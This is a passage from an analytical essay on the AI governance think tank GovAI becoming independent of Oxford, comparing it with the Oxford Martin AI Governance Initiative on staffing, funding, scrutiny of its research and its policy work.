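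International bodies have trusted GovAI's staff with prominent work. Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Garfinkel and Sam Manning helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. GovAI also worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development on a survey about risk thresholds for advanced AI.

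However, the European role didn't require leaving a university. Marta Ziosi, a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, was also a vice-chair for the code, according to the AI Standards Hub. Anderljung's appointment is good evidence of his own reputation, and perhaps of GovAI's, but weak evidence that independence helped him get it.

### AI governance at Oxford after GovAI

Ziosi works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), which started two years after GovAI left and seven months before FHI closed. The Oxford Martin School announced it in *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero, AI and critical metals* (2023). AIGI's purpose was to anticipate risks from AI and help decision-makers regulate it, which is close to what GovAI does.

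Several people have roles at both organizations. Robert Trager directs AIGI with Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. He is also GovAI's international governance lead and a senior research fellow at Oxford's school of government, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*. Ord is a senior researcher at AIGI.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also lists Dafoe as a visiting fellow and Garfinkel as a postdoctoral researcher. Garfinkel runs an organization with about 40 staff, so his listing must be out of date or refer to a minor appointment. Either way, GovAI's leaders have kept some of their Oxford titles through the initiative.

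In March 2025, less than a year after FHI closed, Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 ($5,423,018) over four years for a technical AI governance program at AIGI. The grant was larger than any single published grant to GovAI and covered a longer period than any with a stated term. It was for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. As in 2020, Open Philanthropy was paying for people to earn Oxford degrees, but this time the partner was the Department of Engineering Science.

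The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) planned to support four to eight new doctoral students and hold two conferences a year, according to its *AIGI Spring Newsletter*. The AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship* describes one doctorate, starting in October 2026 and supervised by Osborne and Trager, that AIGI offers jointly with an engineering training center. AIGI lists 14 doctoral affiliates but only about ten people in research or management posts, including Garfinkel. GovAI, by comparison, has 17 researchers.

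Ben Bucknall's career shows how work at GovAI can fit with academic study. While at GovAI, he was a lead author of the 2024 paper that introduced the term "technical AI governance". He is now studying the subject for an Oxford doctorate in engineering and is an affiliate of AIGI, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. He needed a university for the doctorate because GovAI does not award degrees.

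AIGI has still needed some outside help. Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $35,000 for research activities at AIGI, much as donors had once supported GovAI through BERI. The sum is tiny beside the main grant, so AIGI appears to need BERI's help much less than GovAI and FHI did.

### What independence cost

The strongest reason to regret the move is the loss of outside scrutiny. A think tank can publish whatever its managers approve, without going through a journal editor who chooses the reviewers and can reject the paper. GovAI also produces private analysis for governments and companies, which other researchers cannot check. This lack of scrutiny matters more because GovAI helps companies decide how much risk to accept, as well as describing AI policy.

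GovAI does arrange reviews of its own. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, reviewed Righetti's report on bioterrorism. For a report about the chance of a rare disaster, this may well be more useful than comments from two anonymous academics. But GovAI presumably chose the reviewers, and they couldn't block publication. In its summary of the report on data centers in the Emirates, GovAI mentions no comparable review, though it calls the estimates provisional.

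GovAI could easily fix some of this by listing the venue of each paper again, and by saying who reviewed each of its own reports and what the reviewers disagreed with.

GovAI's fellows and Research Scholars also have much less time than a doctoral student, who can spend three or four years on one question. In GovAI's first full survey of former fellows, the average respondent thought the program had advanced their career by a year. People who enjoyed a fellowship may be too generous about it, and a faster career is not the same as deep knowledge of a subject. Someone who wants to write a history of arms control would still be better off at a university.

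The loss of permanence is a weaker objection. Oxford will outlast most charities, but that didn't save FHI or the jobs of its staff. Professors with permanent posts keep their jobs when a grant ends, but few people at GovAI ever had such a post. A doctorate is permanent, whatever happens to the group that paid for it.

Staying at Oxford wouldn't have given GovAI much independence from its main donor either, since Open Philanthropy funded FHI and now funds AIGI's technical program.

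### What it bought

Independence let GovAI choose its own staff and respond quickly to requests. In 2025 its researchers proposed ways for the US Department of Labor to measure AI's effects on jobs and advised the European Commission's research service on the scope of the AI Act. Such work can be useful within weeks, though it may never become a journal article. A think tank can reward people for it, but a philosophy faculty that valued widely cited papers would have had little reason to.

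Oxford researchers can do policy work too. *Governing AI for the public good* (Oxford Martin School, 2026) reports that AIGI's staff and affiliates have held a dialogue in India before an international AI summit and taken senior roles at the EU AI Office. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School have also warned members of Parliament that the UK can't rely on access to the most advanced AI systems. These are the school's own accounts and show little about how much influence its researchers had, but GovAI's claims about its impact have the same weakness.

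AIGI's record suggests that GovAI's main problem was the Faculty of Philosophy, and that another part of Oxford might have suited it better. But AIGI didn't exist in 2021, so GovAI would have had to find another host at Oxford during the hiring freeze. AIGI also started in 2023, when many more people in government and universities took AI governance seriously, so it may have had an easier start than GovAI would have had in 2021.

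GovAI also hosted about ten times as many fellows in 2025 as the maximum number of doctoral students AIGI planned to take in a year. Under the faculty's rules, GovAI would have struggled to hire even the staff to organize such a program.
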